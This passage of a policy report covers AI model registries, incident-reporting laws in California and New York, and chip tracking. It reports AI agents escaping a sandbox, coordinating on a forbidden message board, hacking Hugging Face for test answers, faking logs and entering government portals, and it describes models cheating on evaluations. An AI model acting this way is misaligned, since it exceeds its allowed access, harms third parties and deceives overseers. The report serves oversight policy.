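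The company first tests its own service against the requirements in a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024. It needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. The company sends its results to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and may try out the service. The national office then makes the final check and issues a filing number, which the company displays to users. A company that builds an app on a model that already has a filing number goes through a simpler local registration.

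The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, excluding the apps on the local lists. The system works well for tracking what is on the market, because anyone can look up a service's name, the company behind it and the date it was listed.

Although the procedure is called "filing", it is closer to licensing, because the regulator can send the application back and a service normally cannot open to the public until it has a number. The tests are mostly about speech. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. A model could pass because it refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, even if nobody had carefully measured whether it could help to attack a power grid. The Chinese system shows that a government can run a register of hundreds of AI services, but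 it provides much less evidence that such a register reduces the risks that worried the scientists who first proposed one.

### The American reporting duty of 2023

For about a year, the US government had something close to a confidential model register. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the work from theft, who owned and held the model weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do dangerous things.

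Congress had passed no AI law, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun using this power on AI developers. Republican critics argued that Congress had intended the act for making tanks and steel, not for supervising software.

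In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau whether it had carried out a covered training run or planned one within six months. If so, the bureau would send questions and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty. The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were complete or whether officials did anything useful with them. The plainest lesson is that a duty based on an executive order is easier to end than one based on a statute. The president ended the federal duty alone, while ending New York's would take an act of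 the state legislature or a federal law that overrode it.

### The case for a national model registry

The idea of a register for models goes back at least to July 2023, when the Carnegie Endowment published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. The paper argued that governments could not regulate systems they knew too little about. Officials were debating rules for large models while a handful of companies held almost all the knowledge about those models. A registry would give governments basic information about the models before they committed to anything stricter.

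*AI Model Registries* (2024), by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield, proposes that developers report a model's architecture, its size, the compute and data that went into it, and the results of safety tests. The registry would be enforced mainly by a rule that other businesses may use only registered models, so a developer that didn't register would lose its customers. Fines would be secondary. New York has no such rule, so a cloud company there can host a model whose developer has never filed.

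Suppose researchers discover that someone has planted a backdoor in a widely used training dataset, so that any model trained on it responds to a secret phrase. With New York's list, an official could email each company's first contact and wait for replies. If the register recorded each model's training data and the model it was derived from, the official could spend an afternoon identifying the models likely to be affected, including smaller ones that other firms had distilled from an affected model. Car manufacturers can recall a faulty part because they know which vehicles contain it, and such a register would make something similar possible for AI.

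A useful entry would not need to be long. Combining the 2024 proposal with what the EU and the 2023 order asked for, it might hold the following:

| Entry | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and developer's contact | Reach someone who knows the system during an emergency |
| Parent model, if the developer adapted or distilled another one | Trace a fault through related models |
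| Training compute and how the developer calculated it | Check whether the law applies |
| Main sources of training data | Find models that share a contaminated source |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities, with dates | See which models need attention first |
| Status: in training, internal use, public service or open weights | Know whether anyone can still withdraw it |
| Who holds the weights, and in which countries | Judge the consequences of a theft |
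| Digital fingerprint of the weights | Recognise an exact copy after a leak |

The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. It reveals nothing about the weights, so it is safe to hand over. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, so a thief who trained the model for a few more minutes would have a copy whose fingerprint no longer matched.

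The status line would need the most frequent updates, and it may be the most valuable entry. The EU's notification covers models on their way to the market, and China's filing covers services for the public. Recording internal use would cover the period when a developer runs its own agents on a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The Hugging Face attack happened during such a period.

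An official could spot an entry that contradicted a company's own publications, but confirming the test results, like the compute, would take an inspection.

### Objections and replies

Opponents often say that registration is the first step to licensing. They have some evidence, since China's "filing" works much like a licence, and supporters do hope to build on the register. *AI Model Registries* calls registries a foundational tool for AI governance in its subtitle. A law can keep registration separate from licensing by providing that a complete filing takes effect as soon as the regulator receives it, which leaves officials no approval to withhold. New York's act contains no power to reject a developer, but it lacks this clause, and an office that can decide what a complete statement includes could in theory keep asking for more. A growing gap between the day a company files and the day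 its name appears on the list would be a warning sign, especially if companies began to postpone releases until they were listed.

The objection that registration burdens newcomers is weaker against existing registers. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and its form requires facts that any company secretary has to hand. Each company's share of the office's cost is harder to predict, because the law divides it "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is trivial for Google and 0.2% of revenue for a developer just over the threshold. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would be fairer. The department already has a system for billing virtual currency firms, which pay four estimated instalments a year and then settle the difference.

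Answering follow-up questions is likely to take companies more time than filling in the form. Mätzler remarks that the AI Office's "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title. A model registry would lead to more such questions than a company register because it would give officials more to ask about. A regulator could check for this problem by publishing how many hours companies spend on each filing. If the hours rose every year while the required information stayed the same, the burden would have grown without anyone voting to increase it.

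Developers also worry, with reason, about trade secrets, because a model's size and the make-up of its training data would be valuable to a rival. The usual response is to keep a full version of the register for officials and a short one for the public. New York withholds the contact details, and the EU's list must respect confidential business information. But a company can describe almost anything as confidential, so the public version may leave out too much. The redactions would have gone too far if a journalist could not tell from it whether a well-known model was registered.

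Spies are a more serious problem than rivals, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from a complete register which models were worth stealing and who held the weights. Governments have a poor record of protecting such information. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department was about to start collecting reports on frontier models. The best response is to collect less. A register does not need weights or code. It could record compute in broad bands, and the full results of dangerous-capability tests could stay at the developer's office, where inspectors could read them. This would make the register slightly less useful in an emergency, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. Because a break-in may stay hidden for months, the regulator would also need to hire outsiders to attack the system regularly, and to treat repeated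 successes as a warning that it was not secure.

The objection that registration can't be enforced against foreign or open-weight developers is partly right. A national regulator can require a foreign company to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. Senator Marsha Blackburn's "TRUMP AMERICA AI" bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act* (2026), includes a registration requirement and a public registry for foreign AI developers. These methods work on companies that want to sell in the country, but not on a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights and has no customers to lose.

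For those models, the rule about using only registered models would help somewhat. A cloud company or a bank would have to check the register before running a downloaded model, and if the model had no entry, somebody would have to file one first. If the developer refused to supply the information, the entry would be mostly blank, but the regulator would still know that local businesses were using the model. The rule would not reach people running the model on their own machines. If surveys found that many businesses relied on models with no entry, this part of the scheme would have failed.

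### How a failing register would show

A register can fail without anyone noticing, because a list of companies that complied does not show which others are missing. The regulator has to compare it with a source the developers did not write. This is fairly easy for a company register, because an official can list the firms that released leading models in the past year, remove those below the thresholds, and check whether the rest are registered. New York's first list should make this check possible early in 2027. The number of companies is so small that even one missing name would be a substantial failure.

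The comparison is harder for a model register because some models never become public. Whistleblowers, data centre records and incident reports would help. After each incident, the regulator could check whether the model involved was already on the register and whether its entry was accurate. Repeatedly finding no prior entry would be strong evidence that developers were filing late or leaving models out.

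Old information is easier to detect. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a company's entry in a model register would almost certainly be wrong if it had not changed for a year. New York's two-year renewal is reasonable for addresses and owners but far too slow for models. Contacts can also go out of date within the two years when people change jobs. DIGIT could check them by sending a test message to all three contacts at every company on a weekend and counting how many replied within an hour.

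## Following a model after registration

A register entry can go out of date after the developer files it. To follow a model after registration, a regulator needs to know when training begins, how the model performs in tests, how the company uses it before release, whether anyone has stolen the weights, and what goes wrong in use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports on some of these. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers most of the differences between the two laws.

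| What the regulator needs to know | California | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Training has begun | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Test results | Public report at or before release | Same |
| Use inside the company | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary every three months |
| Theft of the weights | Report only if someone dies or is injured | Same |
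| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Same |
| What employees know | Law protects whistleblowers | No protection in the act |

The first row shows a serious gap. The EU's notification can be due during training, and the 2023 executive order asked for companies' training plans, but neither state receives any such notice. Officials would have to watch the chips and data centres instead. Models can misbehave before they are finished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first left a note for other agents during a training run, two months before the break-in.

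### Test results

When a developer releases a frontier model, or a substantially changed version, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. Leading companies already publish system cards with new models, and these meet the requirement if they contain all this information.

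Neither law prescribes the tests. Each large developer writes its own safety framework and then has to follow it, and there is already a dispute over whether OpenAI did. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the system cards for the next three releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to evaluate the models. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

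The Midas Project found this by comparing two public documents, which is a good argument for making these reports public. But the report can appear on the same day as the model, so a regulator who finds a problem in it has no time to act before release.

Tests can also mislead. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that the models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A model that finds the answers online scores higher than its skill warrants. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which is worse for a regulator because the result looks reassuring. A useful summary of test results would therefore explain whether the safeguards were on, how much computation the model could use, and whether anyone read its attempts. Outside testers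 could then repeat a sample of the tests.

### Government access before release

Officials could also test the models themselves. In the summer of 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described it as close to final on 29 July, but it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would be truly voluntary. The last point matters most, because a company that has to meet the government's conditions before releasing a model is, in effect, applying for a licence.

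Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would give the government access to models 45 days before release. That should be enough time to run serious tests, and a fixed period in law would be harder to withdraw than voluntary access. But it would also delay each release by 45 days, half the cycle of a company that releases a model every three months, unless the government tested the model while the company was finishing its own checks.

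A larger weakness of a countdown to release is that some models are never released. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to offer to the public (OpenAI, 2026), so under a rule based on release dates, the government's 45 days would never have started.

### Use inside the company

The quarterly summaries are meant to cover this period. A large frontier developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The developer may choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer explains it in writing, according to the statute quoted on Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

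The duty is to summarise assessments, so a company that makes fewer has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum requirements a developer has an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The laws require a developer's framework to explain how it manages internal risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight, but the developer writes the framework itself and can promise very little in it.

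A summary also can't include what its writers don't know. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and internet access it was forbidden to use. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. A quarterly summary at the end of June might well have omitted the message board in good faith.

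California keeps these internal-use summaries especially private. Only staff with a specific need to know can access them. The state can pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that permits this doesn't mention the summaries, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is sensible, because a description of an unreleased model's weaknesses would help an attacker. But Arnold and Llerena argue that these summaries may be among the most useful documents for national security, and that it makes little sense to keep them within a state agency. Letting a short list of federal officials read them would solve most of the problem.

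### Stolen weights

Both laws require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights. But the developer has to report a theft of those weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a thief could have them for a year before the state heard about it. This omission is strange, since a warning would be most useful right after the theft.

The developer may not know about the theft either, so it needs a way to recognise its model elsewhere. A digital fingerprint of the file works only on an exact copy. A more durable method is to train the model to give particular odd answers to a few secret prompts. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, tested this method on 11 language models and found that the trained answers could survive some further training.

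Suppose a developer plants ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to any one of them. An investigator sends all ten to a suspicious chatbot, and three of the answers match. The probability of at least three matches by accident is about:

120 × (1/1,000)^3 = 1.2 × 10^-7

The 120 is the number of ways to choose three prompts from ten. The probability is roughly one in eight million, so the investigator can be fairly sure that the chatbot's model derives from the marked one, even though most of the marks are gone.

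The test doesn't show who took the weights or when. Heavy retraining may remove every mark, a filter may block strange prompts, and each test reveals its prompts to whoever runs the chatbot. A dishonest developer could also choose its "secret" prompts after seeing how a rival's model answered them. Requiring developers to deposit sealed copies of their prompts with the regulator in advance would prevent this. The most important limit is that investigators need access to the model, and an intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own machines will never let them test it.

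If investigators seize a suspected copy, they can compare its weights with the original's. A lightly retrained copy stays close to the original, while models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights. A thief can disguise a copy by reordering its internal units without changing its behaviour, so investigators also have to check for reordering.

### What counts as an incident

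California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk by very large losses, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
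- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

The first three require harm that the government would probably hear about anyway. The fourth could provide an early warning, but the company has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk has materially increased. The company may need to investigate before it can decide, but reporting is meant to let officials start an investigation.

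The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials would also want to know how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen anything similar before, and whether the danger is over. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice first and a fuller account once the company has the problem under control, and giving the agency power to ask questions. They would also require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even if no one has been hurt yet.

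### Three incidents with OpenAI's agents

In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models got into other organisations' computers during training and testing. The most serious case began with an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the local news site Mission Local.

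| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and the internet | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload a shared system | Security staff, who don't see the wider problem |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face soon detects an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not who is responsible |
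| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, then to Hugging Face | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and publishes an account | Everyone |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the breach. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI told the public the day after it connected its models to the breach.

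California had little to do with this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California's law excludes deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion by saying it covers safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the harder condition to meet was showing a materially greater catastrophic risk. In July they also saw no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue, but it published this 16 days after the hearing.

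If the incident had qualified and both laws had been in force, the deadlines would have depended on when OpenAI was considered to know about it. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI published its account before both dates. Counted from late May, even California's deadline would have fallen in mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. The starting date therefore matters far more than the difference in length between the two deadlines. New York's office could make a rule on whether a company "knows" something as soon as one of its teams does.

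The second case involved US government websites. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and from the Census Bureau. It found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. The research lab Transluce independently reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. The department found no effect on its systems. Transluce had discovered some of the activity from data on the open web and alerted OpenAI. None of this comes close to meeting the states' definition of an incident, and most of it probably shouldn't, because reading a public web page is not an emergency. But the developer ought to tell the government about an attempt to hack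 a federal department.

Australia waited longest to be told. On 18 June an OpenAI model that was researching healthcare costs entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The public heard another two weeks later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for taking too long. The government caused some of that later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts showing hold-ups in Canberra.

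OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to a server, which investigators were still examining, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side found evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Nobody was injured, so the case would not have met the harm-based parts of California's definition. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's state government, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn the organisation whose system its model has entered.

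By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It notified an organisation when a model had got past its security, might have disrupted its service, or had otherwise affected it badly. This test is more useful than the legal one because a company can apply it without predicting a catastrophe. California's emergency office objects that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and a broader definition would bring in trivial cases. But a state agency could handle 100 short notices from a company of OpenAI's size.

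In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meanwhile, the state had to use legal means to get information from the company. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena and then sued OpenAI over its safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

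California's first annual summary of reported incidents, due from January 2027, will be a simple check on the definition. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by their models in 2026. If the summary contains no incidents for that year, either the definition is too narrow or companies are not complying. The state will publish only anonymous totals, so outsiders may not be able to tell which explanation is right. New York's first summary is due a year later.

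### Identifying agents

Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI or anyone else. An identifier for each agent would help with attribution. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single session, rather than only to the model. A website could use the identifier to look up who runs the agent, what safety certificates the system has and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

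The company running an agent could sign the agent's requests with a secret key. A website would check the signature against a public key, confirm which company was responsible, and report the session number to it. The company could then find that session among millions and stop it. With this system, the Medicare portal's operators might have been able to contact OpenAI in June.

The signature shows which company vouches for the agent, but not whether the agent is behaving well. An agent that has escaped its controls may also leave the signature out. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents used other people's credentials and passed some of their traffic through an outside account. A developer can make evasion harder by adding the identifier at the edge of its network, where the agent can't alter it, but traffic that leaves by another route will be unmarked.

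Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but only if they could tell agents from people, which is getting harder. Identifiers could also let websites track an agent's user, so they should name the company but not the user. They work best for ordinary agents that make mistakes and are much less useful against agents that are trying to hide.

### Employees and outside auditors

In the Hugging Face case, some OpenAI employees saw warning signs before any outsider did. A *New York Times* report, summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), found that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other systems. An employee's disclosure could have reached the state well before an incident report.

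SB 53 protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. The danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, so an employee who noticed a few agents exchanging notes in May could not have been sure of protection. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. One of the three had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two groups examining the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an auditor.

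California's SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause to meet opponents' concerns, according to the analysis for the California State Assembly. METR and Redwood therefore worked on OpenAI's terms. They could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the first signs had appeared in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, so their report, though informative about the models, was not a basis for judging the company.

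The White House then turned to voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

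The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

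These promises are easier to check than the vaguer White House commitments of 2023. In January a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name. But the audits have no completion date, and the auditors report to the company's board instead of a regulator. A company could hire a respected auditor by the deadline and then give it as little access as OpenAI gave METR.

A company can also end voluntary access when the findings become embarrassing. The risk of bad publicity and the accord's mention of possible future laws give it some reason not to. Publishing the auditor's contract would strengthen both reasons, because outsiders could see what the auditor was allowed to examine and notice if the company later narrowed that access.

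## Tracking chips and large data centres

Developers write their own incident reports and can limit what an auditor sees. Hardware is a more independent source of information, because few companies make the chips, officials can count them, and a large training run uses a great deal of power. Chips are also much easier to keep from people than data or algorithms, because sellers can refuse to supply them, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

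Governments track chips for two reasons. One is to enforce export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of certain countries, above all China. The other is to oversee safety by finding out who is training powerful models in any country. American officials have mostly written their chip rules for export enforcement, which limits how much the rules can do for safety.

### How large a training run looks from outside

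Take the same chip as in the earlier examples, which has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of it. In 90 days it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The number of chips needed to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, is:

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000

Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the smaller run needs about 4.5 megawatts and the larger one about 45, as much as 35,000 American homes use.

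| Who might notice | 32,000 chips | 3,200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | One owner with a very large holding | A holding that many companies have |
| Cloud provider, at $2 per chip-hour | A bill of about $140 million | A bill of about $14 million |
| Power company | A large new connection | Demand like that of a factory |
| Satellite image | A big building with rows of cooling units | Probably nothing unusual |

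The larger run would be difficult to hide from all four, while the smaller one would take up only a small part of an existing data centre. Training more slowly also makes a run easier to hide, because it requires fewer chips. A developer that trained for a year could reach 10^26 with only 8,000 chips, though its rivals would have released several models by then.

Legislators can easily set a reporting threshold for data centres too high. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill from Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have required data centres with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second to report to a new federal office. A site would need 100,000 of the chips above to reach that threshold, and could then complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. A site with 32,000 chips could complete the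 same run in 90 days without having to report. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### A register of chips

Under a chip register, the manufacturer would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record the first buyer. Each later owner would record the transfer and the chip's new location. The regulator could then add up each owner's chips, including those held by subsidiaries, and write to anyone with enough chips for a large training run.

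No US law required a general register of this kind in late 2026. American authorities relied on licences, tips, inspections and more improvised methods. In 2025, for example, they were hiding location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which drew on a Reuters investigation. A tracker in a crate can expose one smuggling route, but it cannot show where the chips go once someone has unpacked them.

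A register would have to follow chips through a long supply chain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that chip designers often don't sell to the final user, and that a chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. A false entry at any stage would corrupt all later entries.

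Checking serial numbers isn't enough to prevent chip smuggling. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other machines. An inspector would have found every number on the list in the right building. A better inspection would verify each chip's identity electronically, using a secret key that the manufacturer had stored inside it.

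### How many chips smugglers have moved

In May 2025 Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips, and that one of its systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune.

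The most detailed public estimate, from the research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. By the calculation above, it would be enough for 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations if the chips were in large clusters instead of scattered among many buyers.

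Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates:

- **Chips leaving legitimate trade.** The researchers added up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Their central assumption was that about 25% comes to light, but they allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The median was 530,000.
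- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the estimated number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000.

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China. If either allegation proved wrong, this half of the estimate would fall sharply.

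Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from CNAS's, and Epoch AI based its estimate of Chinese sales on CNAS's method. For part of its evidence, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and more than one can advertise the same chips.

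Trade records reveal more about smuggling routes than about the total number of chips smuggled. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion of chips. Large-scale smuggling is therefore well established, but nobody knows whether the authorities have discovered most of it or a tenth of it.

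### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers quickly must be close by. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and the time taken. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 ÷ 2

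A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and the equipment at each end takes time to respond. If the equipment took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal spent only 6 milliseconds in the fibre, and the chip could be at most 600 km away. But the server can't safely subtract those 4 milliseconds, because a smuggler might have installed faster equipment.

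Delays can therefore only make a chip seem farther away than it is, which makes the test less precise but not wrong. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, Malaysia, just across the water from a server in Singapore. If the chips were really in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km from that server, they could not seem as close as Johor.

| Fastest reply | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
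|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Yes |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | Yes |

The server can send many pings and keep the fastest reply, which removes most chance delays. It is harder to confirm which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply would have to reach a server there in under a millisecond to show that the chip was still in Vietnam.

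*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the timing method from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that satellite positioning is far more precise than timing but easier to fake. The institute thought the timing method could be implemented in software alone for under $1 million. It also thought the method would work best alongside a central chip register, so that a chip's measured location could be checked against where it ought to be.

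The CSET researchers whom Tavenner interviewed compared pings with inspections in person, by post and by video, as well as with inventory software, satellite positioning and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks around it. Only pings and physical inspections met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it is fairly persuasive because it held across such a wide range of them. CSET still wanted inspectors to follow up on what the pings found.

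The key is the weakest part of the method, because someone who extracts it from a chip could leave a small computer in Johor to answer the pings and take the chip to Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

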